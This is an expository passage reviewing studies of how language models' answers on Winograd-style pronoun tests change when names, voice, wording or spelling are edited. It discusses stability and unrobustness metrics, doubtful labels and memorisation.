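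Consistency isn't enough either. A program that always picks the first person mentioned would be perfectly consistent but right only about half the time. One system in the study, which searched the web for evidence and ignored the names, had an expected consistency of 90.07% but an expected accuracy of only 58.78%.

### Seven kinds of edit

Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, made seven kinds of edit to the 285-sentence collection. They wrote the edits by hand, except for names and synonyms, which they drew automatically. They report that the dataset has 2,330 examples, but their counts for each kind of edit add up to 1,760, or 2,045 with the originals.

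The table shows how each edit changes the Sid sentence and whether the result would pass three of the rules an attack might use.

| Edit | Edited sentence, or its beginning | Number made | Same names | Same parse tree | Same pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Sid is explaining his theory to Mark… | 281 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number | Sid and Johnny explained their theory to Mark and Andrew… | 253 | No | No | No |
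| Gender | Lucy explained her theory to Emma… | 155 | No | Yes | No |
| Voice | The theory was explained by Sid to Mark… | 220 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative clause | Sid, which we had seen on the discussion panel with Chris, explained… | 283 | No, adds one | No | Yes |
| Adverb | Sid diligently explained his theory to Mark… | 283 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Synonym or name | John explained his theory to Jad… | 285 | No | Yes | Yes |

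Every row has at least one "no", so an attack that enforced all three rules couldn't make any of these edits to the Sid sentence, not even the nearly harmless adverb edit. None of the edits is meant to replace the special word or the connective, though changing the tense can change the special word's form.

Some of these edits are risky even though people wrote them. The relative clause uses "which" for a person and adds a third man, Chris, to whom "he" could grammatically refer. Sid still comes before Mark in the passive version of their sentence, but switching to the passive can reverse the answer, as it does in the councilmen sentence. Abdou and colleagues could not change the voice of 65 sentences.

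### Stability

To compare answers before and after an edit, Abdou and colleagues used *stability*. Let p_i be the candidate a model chooses for item i, and p′_i its choice after the edit. For n edited items,

S = (number of items where p′_i = p_i) ÷ n.

If an edit changes the name Sid to John, a model that changes its answer from "Sid" to "John" has kept its choice. Three paid online workers also answered each item, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. The table gives stability in per cent.

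| Edit | People | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 96.70 | 89.32 | 91.46 | 96.08 |
| Number | 94.90 | 69.17 | 77.47 | 94.07 |
| Gender | 92.90 | 88.39 | 61.29 | 97.41 |
| Voice | 91.18 | 79.55 | 79.09 | 91.36 |
| Relative clause | 91.11 | 83.75 | 83.75 | 92.22 |
| Adverb | 96.11 | 91.87 | 89.75 | 94.69 |
| Synonym or name | 96.10 | 68.42 | 68.77 | 96.11 |
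| Published average | 94.31 | 81.40 | 79.26 | 95.24 |

(The published averages don't quite match the rows. Plain averages would be 94.1 for people and 94.6 for the trained RoBERTa, so those two are practically tied.)

People's answers were least stable when an edit changed the sentence structure, by adding a relative clause or changing the voice. The untrained models had more trouble with changes to individual words.

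When Abdou and colleagues replaced names and nouns, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 69.82% to 57.54%, or from 199 correct answers to 164. Its stability was 68.77%, which means that it changed its choice on 89 items. Given the net loss of 35 correct answers, 62 of those changes must have been from right to wrong and 27 from wrong to right. If the replacements were an attack with one random attempt per item, the attack's success rate would be 62 ÷ 199, or 31%.

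Accuracy alone would give a misleading comparison between BERT and people. Across the seven edits, BERT's accuracy fell by an average of 1.26 percentage points, compared with 3.83 for people. But BERT changed its answer on almost a fifth of the items, and the changes mostly cancelled out. It also started from 61.75%, not far above guessing, while people started from 97.89% and had little room to improve.

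It isn't clear how much of the instability comes from names. The last edit changes common nouns as well as names, whereas 92% of the gender edits involve a name. BERT was fairly stable on the gender edits (88.39%) and much less so on the last edit (68.42%), which suggests that new common nouns affected it more than new names. RoBERTa did badly on both.

RoBERTa was far more stable after training on WinoGrande, but Abdou and colleagues also scored this version differently. For models without this training, they hid the pronoun and compared the average probability of the words in each candidate, so a name could lose just for being unusual. For the WinoGrande version, they scored each candidate together with the rest of the sentence. Training still seems to matter, because extra training on pronoun problems raised BERT's stability on the synonym and name edits from 68.42% to 85.96% under the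 first scoring method.

The trained RoBERTa did worst on the voice and relative clause edits. Only about 5% of the WinoGrande training sentences are passive and about 6.5% contain a relative clause, so the model may have had too few examples of them to learn from.

High stability can also mean that a model ignores the part of the sentence that matters. Abdou and colleagues tested a simple baseline that picks the candidate most associated with the special words. Its average stability was 96.27%, higher than people's, but its accuracy was 54.24%. BERT had a milder version of this fault. In one pair of sentences, Alice looks for Jade in a crowd and spots her because "she" always has good luck or, in the other version, because "she" always wears a red turban. BERT gave Alice a much higher probability both times, although "she" is Jade in the turban version. Across the dataset, the probability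 BERT gave a candidate when that candidate was the right answer correlated at about 0.75 with the probability it gave the same candidate when that candidate was the wrong answer.

### What a valid label costs

Abdou and colleagues meant every edit to preserve the answer, but they still had people check. They accepted only native English speakers in the United States with strong records on the platform. Three judgments on each of the 1,760 edited sentences took about 26 hours in total, based on the recorded average times. If each judgment earned the stated $0.12, they cost about $630, so the checking was cheap compared with writing the edits.

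All three workers agreed on 82–83% of items, except for gender edits, where they agreed on 78%. They also agreed on 82% of the original sentences, so most of the disagreement did not come from editing. With this much disagreement, one reader per sentence is too few.

A second check tested whether the edits made the answer easier to guess from word association. Abdou and colleagues used *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), which compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would by chance:

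PMI(w, c) = log[p(w, c) ÷ (p(w) × p(c))].

They calculated the average PMI between each candidate and the special words, then subtracted the wrong candidate's score from the correct one's. They repeated this with the full text in place of the special words. On average the difference shrank after editing, so the edits did not generally give the answer away, though they may have done so in individual items.

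Finally, three linguistics graduate students reviewed the 99 edited sentences on which most workers had chosen the wrong candidate. Unlike the workers, the students could also mark a sentence as too ambiguous to answer.

| Edit | Workers' majority wrong | Experts: ambiguous | Experts: recorded answer | Experts: not the recorded answer | Doubtful labels, share of all such edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
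| Tense | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Number | 14 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 2.0% |
| Gender | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.3% |
| Voice | 17 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Relative clause | 25 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 4.2% |
| Adverb | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 | 0.7% |
| Synonym or name | 9 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Total | 99 | 10 | 67 | 22 | 1.8% |

The last column counts a label as doubtful if the experts found the sentence ambiguous or didn't give the recorded answer. By this measure, 32 of the 1,760 labels are doubtful. Most of the workers' errors were apparently slips, since the experts gave the recorded answer on 67 of the 99 sentences. Slips made up a smaller share of the errors on relative clauses, where almost half involved doubtful labels.

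The true number of doubtful labels is probably higher than 32, because the experts saw only sentences that the workers had got wrong, and workers who guess on an ambiguous sentence will match the recorded answer about half the time. But editing may not have caused all the problems. The workers' majority was also wrong on six of the unedited sentences, and any fault in those would carry over to their edited versions.

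These doubtful labels hardly matter for the untrained models, but they matter more for better ones. Untrained RoBERTa changed its answer on 31% of the synonym and name edits, while only 1.8% of those labels are doubtful. The version trained on WinoGrande changed its answer on about 22 of the 283 sentences with relative clauses, and 12 sentences of that type have doubtful labels. In the worst case, bad items could explain more than half of those changes. An attack on this model would report these answer changes, so its results would need a human check even if people had written every edit.

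### Names in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt gives a model worked examples before the question. In *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) tested whether the names in such prompts affect the answers. They put five examples in each prompt and replaced the main name in the examples, in the question, or in both. If a sentence contained a pronoun, they used only names that matched it.

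They tested two old models, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J, on simple reasoning puzzles (bAbI), family relationships (CLUTRR) and school maths (GSM8K). None of these is a Winograd test. They tried 200 names on one set of questions, then used the best and worst on a separate test set. For the best names, they took a majority vote over the top ten. The table gives Flan-T5-XL's test accuracy when names were replaced in both the examples and the question.

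| Task | Original names | Ten best names, by vote | Worst names |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI task 12 | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| bAbI task 14 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 76.6% |
| bAbI task 16 | 53.3% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
| CLUTRR | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| GSM8K | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

Goodarzi and colleagues summarise the effect as a change of between −2.7 and +8.0 percentage points. The gain of 8.0 is the test result for task 16. The loss of 2.7 comes from the first set of questions for task 12, where the loss on the test set was 2.5. CLUTRR had a larger loss on the first set, 7.6 points, but no loss on the test set.

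The choice of name probably explains only part of the gain of 8.0. Even the worst names improved accuracy on task 16, which suggests that the replacement procedure itself helped. The procedure puts the same name in several examples, which makes the prompt more repetitive, as Goodarzi and colleagues acknowledge. Voting over ten versions of a prompt can also raise accuracy.

Names clearly had some effect, but nobody found out why. Goodarzi and colleagues checked whether the effect depended on how common a name was, how many pieces the model split it into, or how predictable it made the prompt, but none of these explained the results. The best names also differed from task to task. An attacker therefore can't assume that a rare name will work better than a common one.

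### Newer models

These studies all tested old models, so their results don't show how current models handle renamed Winograd sentences. Later tests such as *EvoGrad* (Sun and Emami, 2024) and *WinoWhat* (2025) use rewritten sentences and more recent models. The best recent evidence on names alone comes from other tasks.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 school maths questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each. Accuracy varied from one set of versions to another even when only the names changed, but it stayed much closer to the original score than when the numbers changed.

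These small differences are easy to overinterpret. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on the main version of that benchmark, which changes names and numbers together. They treated the 50 versions of each question as related rather than independent, and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight models. The new questions also contained larger numbers, which accounted for some of the effect. The same caution applies to edited Winograd items, because seven edits of one sentence are not independent tests.

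Newer models' average accuracy has been fairly steady. In *MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026), changing names alone did not necessarily lower accuracy on maths questions in nine languages. When the questions also included an irrelevant sentence, GPT-5's average fell from 81.5% to 79.5% and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 90.2% to 88.4%.

Many answers can still change without much effect on the average, as happened with BERT. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) compared models' answers to each maths question before and after changing the names. Three small models went from right to wrong on 18.2% to 27.3% of the questions. Han and colleagues did not report how many answers went from wrong to right, so these figures do not measure the change in accuracy.

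Renaming still has larger effects in some tasks. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) tests whether models recognise insincere politeness in scenes with several characters. Consistent renaming lowered average accuracy by 3.54 to 9.74 points for four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, but not for a fifth. The models ran without extended reasoning, which may have made them more sensitive to renaming. If some of the characters appeared in their training data, the original names may also have provided useful information, unlike "Sid" and "Mark".

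Even with consistent renaming, that study removed 17 of its 525 questions (3.2%) because they depended on the original names or remained unresolved after checking. Two language models checked the renamed questions without access to the answers, and a coding assistant then checked the remaining doubts against the source text.

### What freezing names hides

Keeping names fixed avoids these label problems but hides errors that depend on a name. Sun and Emami, for example, replaced random words with synonyms in the last step of building their dataset but skipped named entities, so that step can't show whether a model prefers one name to another.

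Names don't need to be frozen in most items with ordinary first names, because consistent renaming doesn't change the correct answer. An experimenter can still freeze names in the main attack and test renaming separately. If the model changes its choice only in the renaming test, the new name is the likely cause.

The second test should use more than one new name per candidate, because a single random pair may happen to be easy or hard. *John praised Mary because he?* (2021), a study of how models interpret pronouns, builds 200 name combinations from ten male and ten female names and averages the model's responses. Averaging gives a fairer estimate of how the model handles the sentence itself, but it hides the effect of names unless the experimenter also reports the spread.

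An attacker trying to find faults would instead look for the worst name. *What's in a Name?* (2020) searches for the replacements that most help and most hurt a model on tasks including coreference, and counts a prediction as stable only if it survives every replacement tried. This measure is much stricter than the stability that Abdou and colleagues report. Suppose each new name has a 5% chance of changing a model's answer, independently of the others. Then 95% of answers would survive one replacement, but only 36% would survive 20. A stability figure therefore means little without the number of replacements tried.

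## Sentences rewritten by language models and checked by people

Abdou and colleagues wrote most of their edits by hand. A language model can write thousands quickly, so people only have to check them. How much we can trust the labels then depends on what the checkers are asked. They might judge whether the new sentence is good English, whether it contains the intended change, or what the pronoun refers to, but only the last judgment tests whether the label is correct.

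### Moving the blank to the end

Researchers at the University of Antwerp built *WinoWhat* by paraphrasing WinoGrande's validation set, which has 1,267 items and, unlike the test set, public answers. Every paraphrase was meant to end with the blank. They asked five language models to rewrite each sentence, chose the best version by hand, and adjusted it where necessary. The *WinoWhat* preprint lists where the final sentences came from:

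| Source of the final sentence | Items |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 336 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 109 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 105 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 95 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 76 |
| Adjusted by hand | 433 |
| Original sentence, already in the right form | 31 |

People therefore had to step in for 37% of the 1,185 items. The researchers excluded the other 82 items in the validation set (6.5%) because they judged the original sentences faulty, for instance ungrammatical or too easy to answer from word association. This share is close to the 5% of test items that Ojastu and colleagues found ambiguous or mislabelled, though the two teams used different criteria. The Antwerp researchers also left 22 doubtful items out of their experiments.

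The prompt told the models not to change the meaning and gave four worked examples, but one of them reverses the answer. In the original sentence, Jill buys a new dress for a ceremony but wears an old hat, and "She figured the _ would be less noticeable." The blank is the hat. The example's rewrite ends with "the more noticeable item would be the _", which makes the blank the dress. A language model that imitated this example would produce fluent sentences whose recorded answers are wrong.

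Three of the researchers then rated a sample of 100 paraphrases on whether the sentence was grammatical and whether the blank came at the end. All three accepted 85 of the paraphrases, and at least two accepted 97. The rewritten sentence about Jill would meet both criteria. Whoever chose the paraphrases probably noticed many reversed answers, but *WinoWhat* does not report how many answers stayed the same.

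All ten models in the main experiment did worse on the paraphrases. The last column shows the share of paraphrases that would need a reversed answer to explain a model's whole drop.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Drop in points | Reversed answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69% | 58% | 11 | 29% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 72% | 62% | 10 | 23% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% | 8 | 14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% | 9 | 25% |
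| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% | 6 | 13% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% | 10 | 31% |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% | 7 | 35% |
| OPT 6.7B | 66% | 54% | 12 | 38% |
| OPT 13B | 65% | 56% | 9 | 30% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% | 11 | 29% |

The last column comes from a short calculation. Suppose a model has accuracy a on the originals and would do equally well on correctly labelled paraphrases. If a share e of the paraphrases has a reversed answer, its measured accuracy is

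a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = a − e(2a − 1),

so e equals the drop divided by 2a − 1.

All the models saw the same paraphrases, so e, the share with reversed answers, must be the same for all of them. Unless the paraphrasing helped Gemma 2 9B, e can't be much above 13%. At that rate, reversed answers would account for about 5 of the 11 points that LLaMA 2 7B lost. The true share is probably well below 13%, because people chose or adjusted every sentence. Reversed answers may have enlarged the drop, but something else must have caused most of it.

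### Whether moving the blank changes the task

The models in this experiment read from left to right, and the new position of the blank forced a change in how the researchers scored them. Let u be the text before the blank, o one of the two options, and v the text after the blank. The log-probability that a model gives to the completed sentence has three parts:

log P(u, o, v) = log P(u) + log P(o | u) + log P(v | u, o).

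The first part is the same for both options. On the original sentences, the researchers used partial scoring, which compares only the third part. When the blank comes last, there is no third part, so they compared the second part instead. The sentences and the scoring rule therefore changed together, and *WinoWhat* acknowledges that the results can't separate their effects. The researchers plan another set of paraphrases without the rule about the blank, which would let them use the old scoring on reworded sentences.

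They prefer the new rule because it directly measures how well each option fits, whereas partial scoring can reward an option merely because the rest of the sentence follows it smoothly. But the second part tends to favour common words. It also tends to favour shorter options, because an option made of several tokens adds up several negative log-probabilities. Partial scoring avoids this problem, and it made the small GPT-2 much more consistent when Trichelair and colleagues swapped the candidates. Some of the drop on the paraphrases could therefore come from a bias towards more common or shorter options.

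The baseline scores also need care. Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the original sentences, below both smaller Gemma models, although its developers report 83.7% on WinoGrande. Something in the set-up probably lowered its score, so its 10-point drop is hard to interpret.

Moving the blank changes less for a human reader. As Porada notes, WinoGrande uses blanks because Winograd schemas can often be recast that way, though researchers still often describe its items as pronoun problems. A reader filling in a blank only has to choose the noun that makes sense, without interpreting a pronoun, which probably makes rewording safer. In the councilmen sentence, the passive changes who "they" refers to, but a reader filling in a blank would probably rely less on word order.

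The paraphrases sound different from the originals. Putting the blank last often produced constructions such as "the closer choice was the _", which is close to an explicit question. *WinoWhat* concedes that some of the results are less natural, but argues that a robust model should handle them because the task is still to find the right noun. This is a fair demand on a model that answers questions, but less fair when the experimenter infers the answer from word probabilities, which depend on how usual the phrasing is.

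### Whether the models had memorised the originals

A model that memorized a sentence and its answer from its training text could lose that advantage when someone rewords the sentence. The Antwerp researchers tested this explanation in two ways.

They first searched the training text of two model families that use public data. The Pile, which the Pythia models were trained on, contained none of the validation items. Pythia 12B still fell from 63% on the originals to 52% on the paraphrases, a gap that verbatim memory can't explain. The smallest Pythia model fell only from 54% to 53%, because it was near chance to begin with. Larger Pythia models did better on the originals but no better on the paraphrases.

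RedPajama, which the researchers used as the training text of LLaMA 1, contained 22 of the items, each appearing once, in an academic paper. The LLaMA 1 models were not significantly more accurate on these 22 than on the rest (the p-values for the four model sizes ranged from 0.054 to 0.267). But a test on 22 items is weak, and the lowest p-value is just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

The second approach was to paraphrase 100 items from the Winograd collection, which many models have seen in training, and 100 from WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private. The researchers labelled the test items themselves. Averages over the ten models in the main experiment are:

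| Collection | Original | Paraphrase | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 |
| WinoGrande test set, 100 items | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 |
| Winograd collection, 100 items | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 |

Paraphrasing lowered the models' accuracy about as much on the private items as on the public ones, so memorisation probably contributes little to WinoGrande scores. It may contribute more to scores on the Winograd collection, since RedPajama contains 58.2% of its items and The Pile about 30%. If the Winograd sentences were simply easier than WinoGrande's, they should have stayed easier after paraphrasing, but accuracy on all three sets of paraphrases was nearly the same. Memorisation fits this pattern well, although paraphrasing may also damage a carefully built Winograd sentence more than a looser one.

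*WinoWhat* points out that the search looked for exact copies, so it would miss reworded items, and that developers may have used WinoGrande questions in later stages of training that outsiders cannot inspect.

### Asking people for the new answer

In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to make 17 kinds of edit to texts from several tasks, usually with one change per text. They then had people solve the edited items, which tests the labels directly. The pronoun task uses KnowRef, whose items each have a sentence, a pronoun and two candidates, as in the Winograd Schema Challenge. There are about 100 edited items for each kind of edit.

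The edits went through an automatic filter and two rounds of human checks:

1. The filter used edit distance, which counts the small changes needed to turn one text into another. This can catch a rewrite that strays too far, but it does nothing to protect the answer, because inserting "not" is a very small change.
2. Four paid online workers looked at each edit and judged whether it followed the instructions and made fluent sense. Hidden control questions identified careless workers, whose votes the researchers discarded. An edit needed a majority of the remaining votes.
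3. In the second round, workers did the task itself, such as choosing the pronoun's antecedent. If the majority answer differed from the old label, it became the new one.

Many of GPT-4o's edits failed the first round of checking. Across all tasks, workers accepted 82% of the edits that introduced names and objects from other regions, 76% of the passives, 73% of the negations and 59% of the edits that swapped two people's grammatical roles. The unweighted average acceptance rate over the 14 kinds of edit with published figures is 74%.

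The second round shows why somebody has to solve the edited items. Swapping the roles, as in turning "Bob sued Bill" into "Bill sued Bob", changed the answer on 82% of the pronoun items, and negation changed it on 49%. Either keeping or reversing all the old labels for negated sentences would therefore make about half of them wrong.

The 82% is lower than one might expect, because fully swapping two interchangeable people always changes the correct name. In the other 18%, GPT-4o may have swapped only some of the mentions, the answer may have depended on facts about a particular candidate, or the workers may have made mistakes.

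Otmakhova and colleagues list changed answers on pronoun items only for role swaps and negations. They give no figure for passives, although a few of the hand-written passives from Abdou and colleagues had doubtful labels.

### The unrobustness score

Let s(x) be 1 if a model answers item x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. For n items x_i and their edited versions x′_i, the *unrobustness* score is

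U = (100 ÷ n) × (|s(x′_1) − s(x_1)| + … + |s(x′_n) − s(x_n)|).

If an edit changes an item's label, the model's answer to the edited version is scored against the new label. Each item on which the model gets exactly one of the two versions right adds to the score U, so improvements count as much as losses. If editing 100 items makes a model lose ten correct answers and gain eight, accuracy falls by only 2 points but U is 18.

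When an edit leaves all the labels unchanged, U is 100 minus the stability percentage used for the hand-edited sentences. U means something different when labels change. A model that ignored the edit and always kept the same name would have a U of about 82 on the role swaps and 49 on the negations, while random guessing would give about 50 on any edit.

An earlier version of the study used a net measure instead. With A and B as the percentage accuracy before and after the edit, it was

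(B − A) × log A ÷ log 100.

On this measure, the large models dropped notably on pronoun items only for negation and Singaporean English, and in each case only two of the three models dropped. Passives later turned out to have the highest unrobustness of all, which suggests that the gains and losses on passives had mostly cancelled out, as they did when Abdou and colleagues tested BERT.

### Results on pronouns

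Otmakhova and colleagues published a revised study of eight models in March 2026. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and T5 on the task, but only prompted GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. The brackets give the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.

| Edit | Average of eight models | BERT | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 26.2 | 35.8 | 9.5 (5.1 to 17.0) |
| Negation | 24.4 | 25.5 | 22.4 (15.3 to 31.7) |
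| Swapped grammatical roles | 21.9 | 30.6 | 16.7 (9.8 to 26.9) |
| Casual style | 15.8 | 16.0 | 14.0 (8.5 to 22.1) |
| Replacing a word with a related one | 9.2 | 8.0 | 10.0 (5.5 to 17.4) |
| Names and objects from other regions | 8.2 | 8.0 | 6.0 (2.8 to 12.5) |
| Spelling mistake | 5.5 | 11.2 | 7.1 (3.5 to 14.0) |

Newer models do much better on passives. GPT-5's 9.5% is close to the 9% rate at which people changed their majority answer on Abdou and colleagues' hand-written passives, though the two studies used different sentences.

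On negation, by contrast, all eight models scored between 21.4 and 30.6, with almost no progress from BERT to GPT-5. Negation may really be hard for language models, but unreliable labels would produce the same pattern, because a bad label penalises good and bad models alike. The original labels came with KnowRef and the new ones from online workers. If the original label is wrong and the new one is right, a model that understands both sentences still adds to U. Negation can also leave a pronoun without a clear antecedent, as in "Sid didn't explain his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", which barely makes sense. The first round of checks should remove such sentences, but milder cases may get through.

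Some of the weakness is probably real. In school maths problems, where anyone can calculate the new answer, negation was again the worst edit, with an average score of 12.8. No other edit scored above 4.0.

GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 also ran at a setting that makes their answers vary slightly between runs, so some changes in their answers may not be caused by the edits. For GPT-5 the effect seems small, since its score for punctuation changes was only 2.0. Otmakhova and colleagues told GPT-5 which kind of edit each text contained, but this didn't help consistently.

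### The same edit in different tasks

The effect of an edit depends heavily on the task. The five prompted models were tested on all the tasks below, so their averages give a fairer comparison across tasks than the averages over every model.

| Task | Names and objects from other regions | Passive | Negation | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns | 7.0 | 19.6 | 24.3 | 4.5 |
| Finding names in a text | 25.0 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
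| Spotting contradictions in dialogue | 14.3 | 5.2 | 28.2 | 4.0 |
| School maths | 4.0 | 2.6 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| Following instructions | 10.8 | 9.8 | 23.2 | 5.8 |

(The scores for finding names measure overlap with a list of correct names, so they aren't strictly on the same scale.)

Passives reorder the two candidates, which matters for pronouns because readers and models use word order to guess the antecedent. Order matters much less for finding names, and less still for adding up the numbers in a maths problem. New names matter more in name-finding, where the model must recognise them, than in pronoun items, where they are mostly labels for two people. Names may still matter for pronouns despite their low score, because GPT-4o made only one set of replacements and did not search for difficult ones.

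In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) separated changes of words from changes of structure. They had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite three tests: MMLU, a test of general knowledge; SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases marked out of 50. For the word changes, Llama had to return a log of every substitution with the new text. For the structural changes, a parser identified the subject, object and other parts of the main clause, and a rule determined which changes were possible, such as active to passive. Llama then made one of them.

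| Test | Average drop after word changes | Average drop after structural changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the correct answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (marks out of 50) | 1.25 marks | 0.54 marks |

Here the 23 models had more trouble with new words than with new structure, whereas on KnowRef passives caused much more trouble than related words. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks, since a knowledge question often depends on a technical term, while resolving a pronoun often depends on how two people relate to each other. The measures also differ. Kostić and colleagues report net drops, which can hide changes in both directions.

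The word changes on MMLU also affected the answer options. One question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", although the instructions said to preserve technical terms. The answer key is still correct, but the question now partly tests whether a model recognises an odd name for a famous theory. The structural version in the published example did not change the options. On SQuAD, the difference between word changes and structural changes was much smaller, which may be partly because the instructions required the answer string in the passage to stay unchanged.

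Kostić and colleagues report no human check of the edits, which makes it hard to interpret their finding that larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones on MMLU. They take this as evidence that large models are less robust on that test. But if the edits made a share e of the four-option questions unanswerable, and models had to guess on those, a model with original accuracy a would lose e(a − 0.25), which is more for more accurate models. With e at 16%, GPT-OSS-120b would lose 9.8 points and Gemma 3 1B would lose 2.2. They actually lost 9.7 and 2.7. This doesn't prove that the edits made 16% of the questions unanswerable, but unanswerable questions alone could produce the pattern.

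The structural rules would be unsafe for Winograd items even if the language model followed them perfectly, because they allow the passive version of the councilmen sentence, which has a different answer. Kostić and colleagues count this kind of change as meaning-preserving, which is correct for trivia questions.

### Typing errors and numbers

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) edits text with simple rules instead of a language model. The rules replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swap two adjacent letters, or insert fillers such as "um". The paper applies them to a yes-or-no reading test, two tests of everyday reasoning and the GSM8K school maths problems.

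Typing errors in 10% of the words lowered accuracy considerably. Swapped letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 84.5% to 56.9% on the maths problems, but only from 87.8% to 81.2% on the reading test. Wrong keys lowered GPT-5.4's average over the four tests from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% with its reasoning mode on. Fillers had almost no effect on the open models tested with them.

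Zhu and colleagues trace this to how models split text into tokens. A typing error breaks a familiar word into rare fragments, whereas "um" is already familiar. They argue that tasks differ in whether the model can recover the damaged information from the rest of the text. A misspelled word in a reading passage often has clues around it, but a number in a maths problem usually appears only once.

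Their figures support this but also show a problem with the labels. Among maths problems that a model had solved, swapping characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap changed a number and 33% of the time otherwise. As Zhu and colleagues note, a number with swapped digits is still a valid number. If 12 becomes 21, the correct answer usually changes, and a model that solves the new problem correctly is marked wrong. Scoring a Winograd twin against the original answer has the same fault. The 33% is better evidence of a weakness in the models because it excludes those cases.

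Otmakhova and colleagues found far smaller effects from misspellings in maths problems, with an average score of 0.8. They made only one spelling change per problem and checked that the problem still had a solution and the expected answer. Zhu and colleagues changed about one word in ten and don't report such a check. The number of changes and the checking could both explain the gap.

### Advantages and costs of human filtering

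When people filter the edits before any model is tested on them, wrong labels don't become concentrated as they do among an attack's successes. But as with the hand-edited sentences, a few wrong labels can noticeably affect an accurate model's score. GPT-5's score of 9.5 on passives corresponds to 9 changed answers out of 95. If three of the 95 labels were wrong, they could account for a third of those changes.

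The small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude 3.5 changed its answer on 15 of the 95 passives and GPT-5 on 9, but their confidence intervals overlap widely. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items. Otmakhova and colleagues paid workers €7,233 at €12 an hour, enough for about 600 hours across several tasks. *WinoWhat* has over a thousand items, but people formally checked only 100 of them and were not asked to give the answer.

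The model that writes the edits may also be tested on them, and it might handle its own wording better than other models do. There is little sign of this so far. GPT-4o's average unrobustness on pronouns was 12.7, higher than Claude 3.5's 9.7 and Llama 3.1's 10.7. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on the MMLU questions it had reworded, while Mistral Large, which had almost the same original accuracy, lost 9.4.

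For each kind of edit, Otmakhova and colleagues also compared how often GPT-4o's edits passed the first check with how well GPT-4o handled such edits, and found no clear relation. This shows that being good at writing a kind of edit doesn't make a model good at handling it, but it doesn't rule out that GPT-4o has an advantage on sentences it phrased itself. It is simpler to use editors that aren't being tested, as the Antwerp researchers did with their five editing models.

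The four studies tested few recent models on pronoun problems. The newest models in the Antwerp experiments are from the Gemma 2 family, released in 2024. On edited pronoun items, Otmakhova and colleagues tested no Gemini model and no Claude model after 3.5. Kostić and colleagues included Gemini 2.5 Flash and small versions of GPT-5, and Zhu and colleagues included GPT-5.4, but neither study used pronoun problems. None of the four tested a model released in 2026 on pronouns. The most recent evidence on reworded pronoun items comes from tests of GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which used at most about 100 sentences for each kind of edit.

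## Edits that deliberately change the answer or its cues

Most of the edits so far were meant to preserve the correct answer, although some changed it anyway. GPT-4o's negations, for example, changed it on about half the pronoun items. Some researchers deliberately change the special word or the candidates, and have people write or check the items to keep the labels valid. These tests can find errors that answer-preserving edits miss.

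### Fickle and obstinate errors

A model can change its answer when it should keep it, or keep its answer when it should change it. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call inputs that cause the first error *fickle* adversarial examples and inputs that cause the second *obstinate* ones. Let f be the model, c(x) the correct answer for text x, and x′ an edited version of a text that the model answers correctly. Then

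- x′ is fickle if f(x′) ≠ f(x) but c(x′) = c(x);
- x′ is obstinate if f(x′) = f(x) but c(x′) ≠ c(x).

The twin of a Winograd sentence is a ready-made test of whether a model changes its answer when it should. A model fails the test if it answers "Sid" for both "he couldn't convince him" and "he couldn't understand him".

Answer-preserving edits can't reveal this error. If a model answers x correctly and never changes its choice, then f(x′) = f(x) = c(x) = c(x′) for every edit that keeps the answer. The model is therefore always right on these edits, with 100% stability, even though it is wrong on every edit that changes the answer. Swapping the candidates helps only partly, because a model that always picks the first person mentioned still passes.

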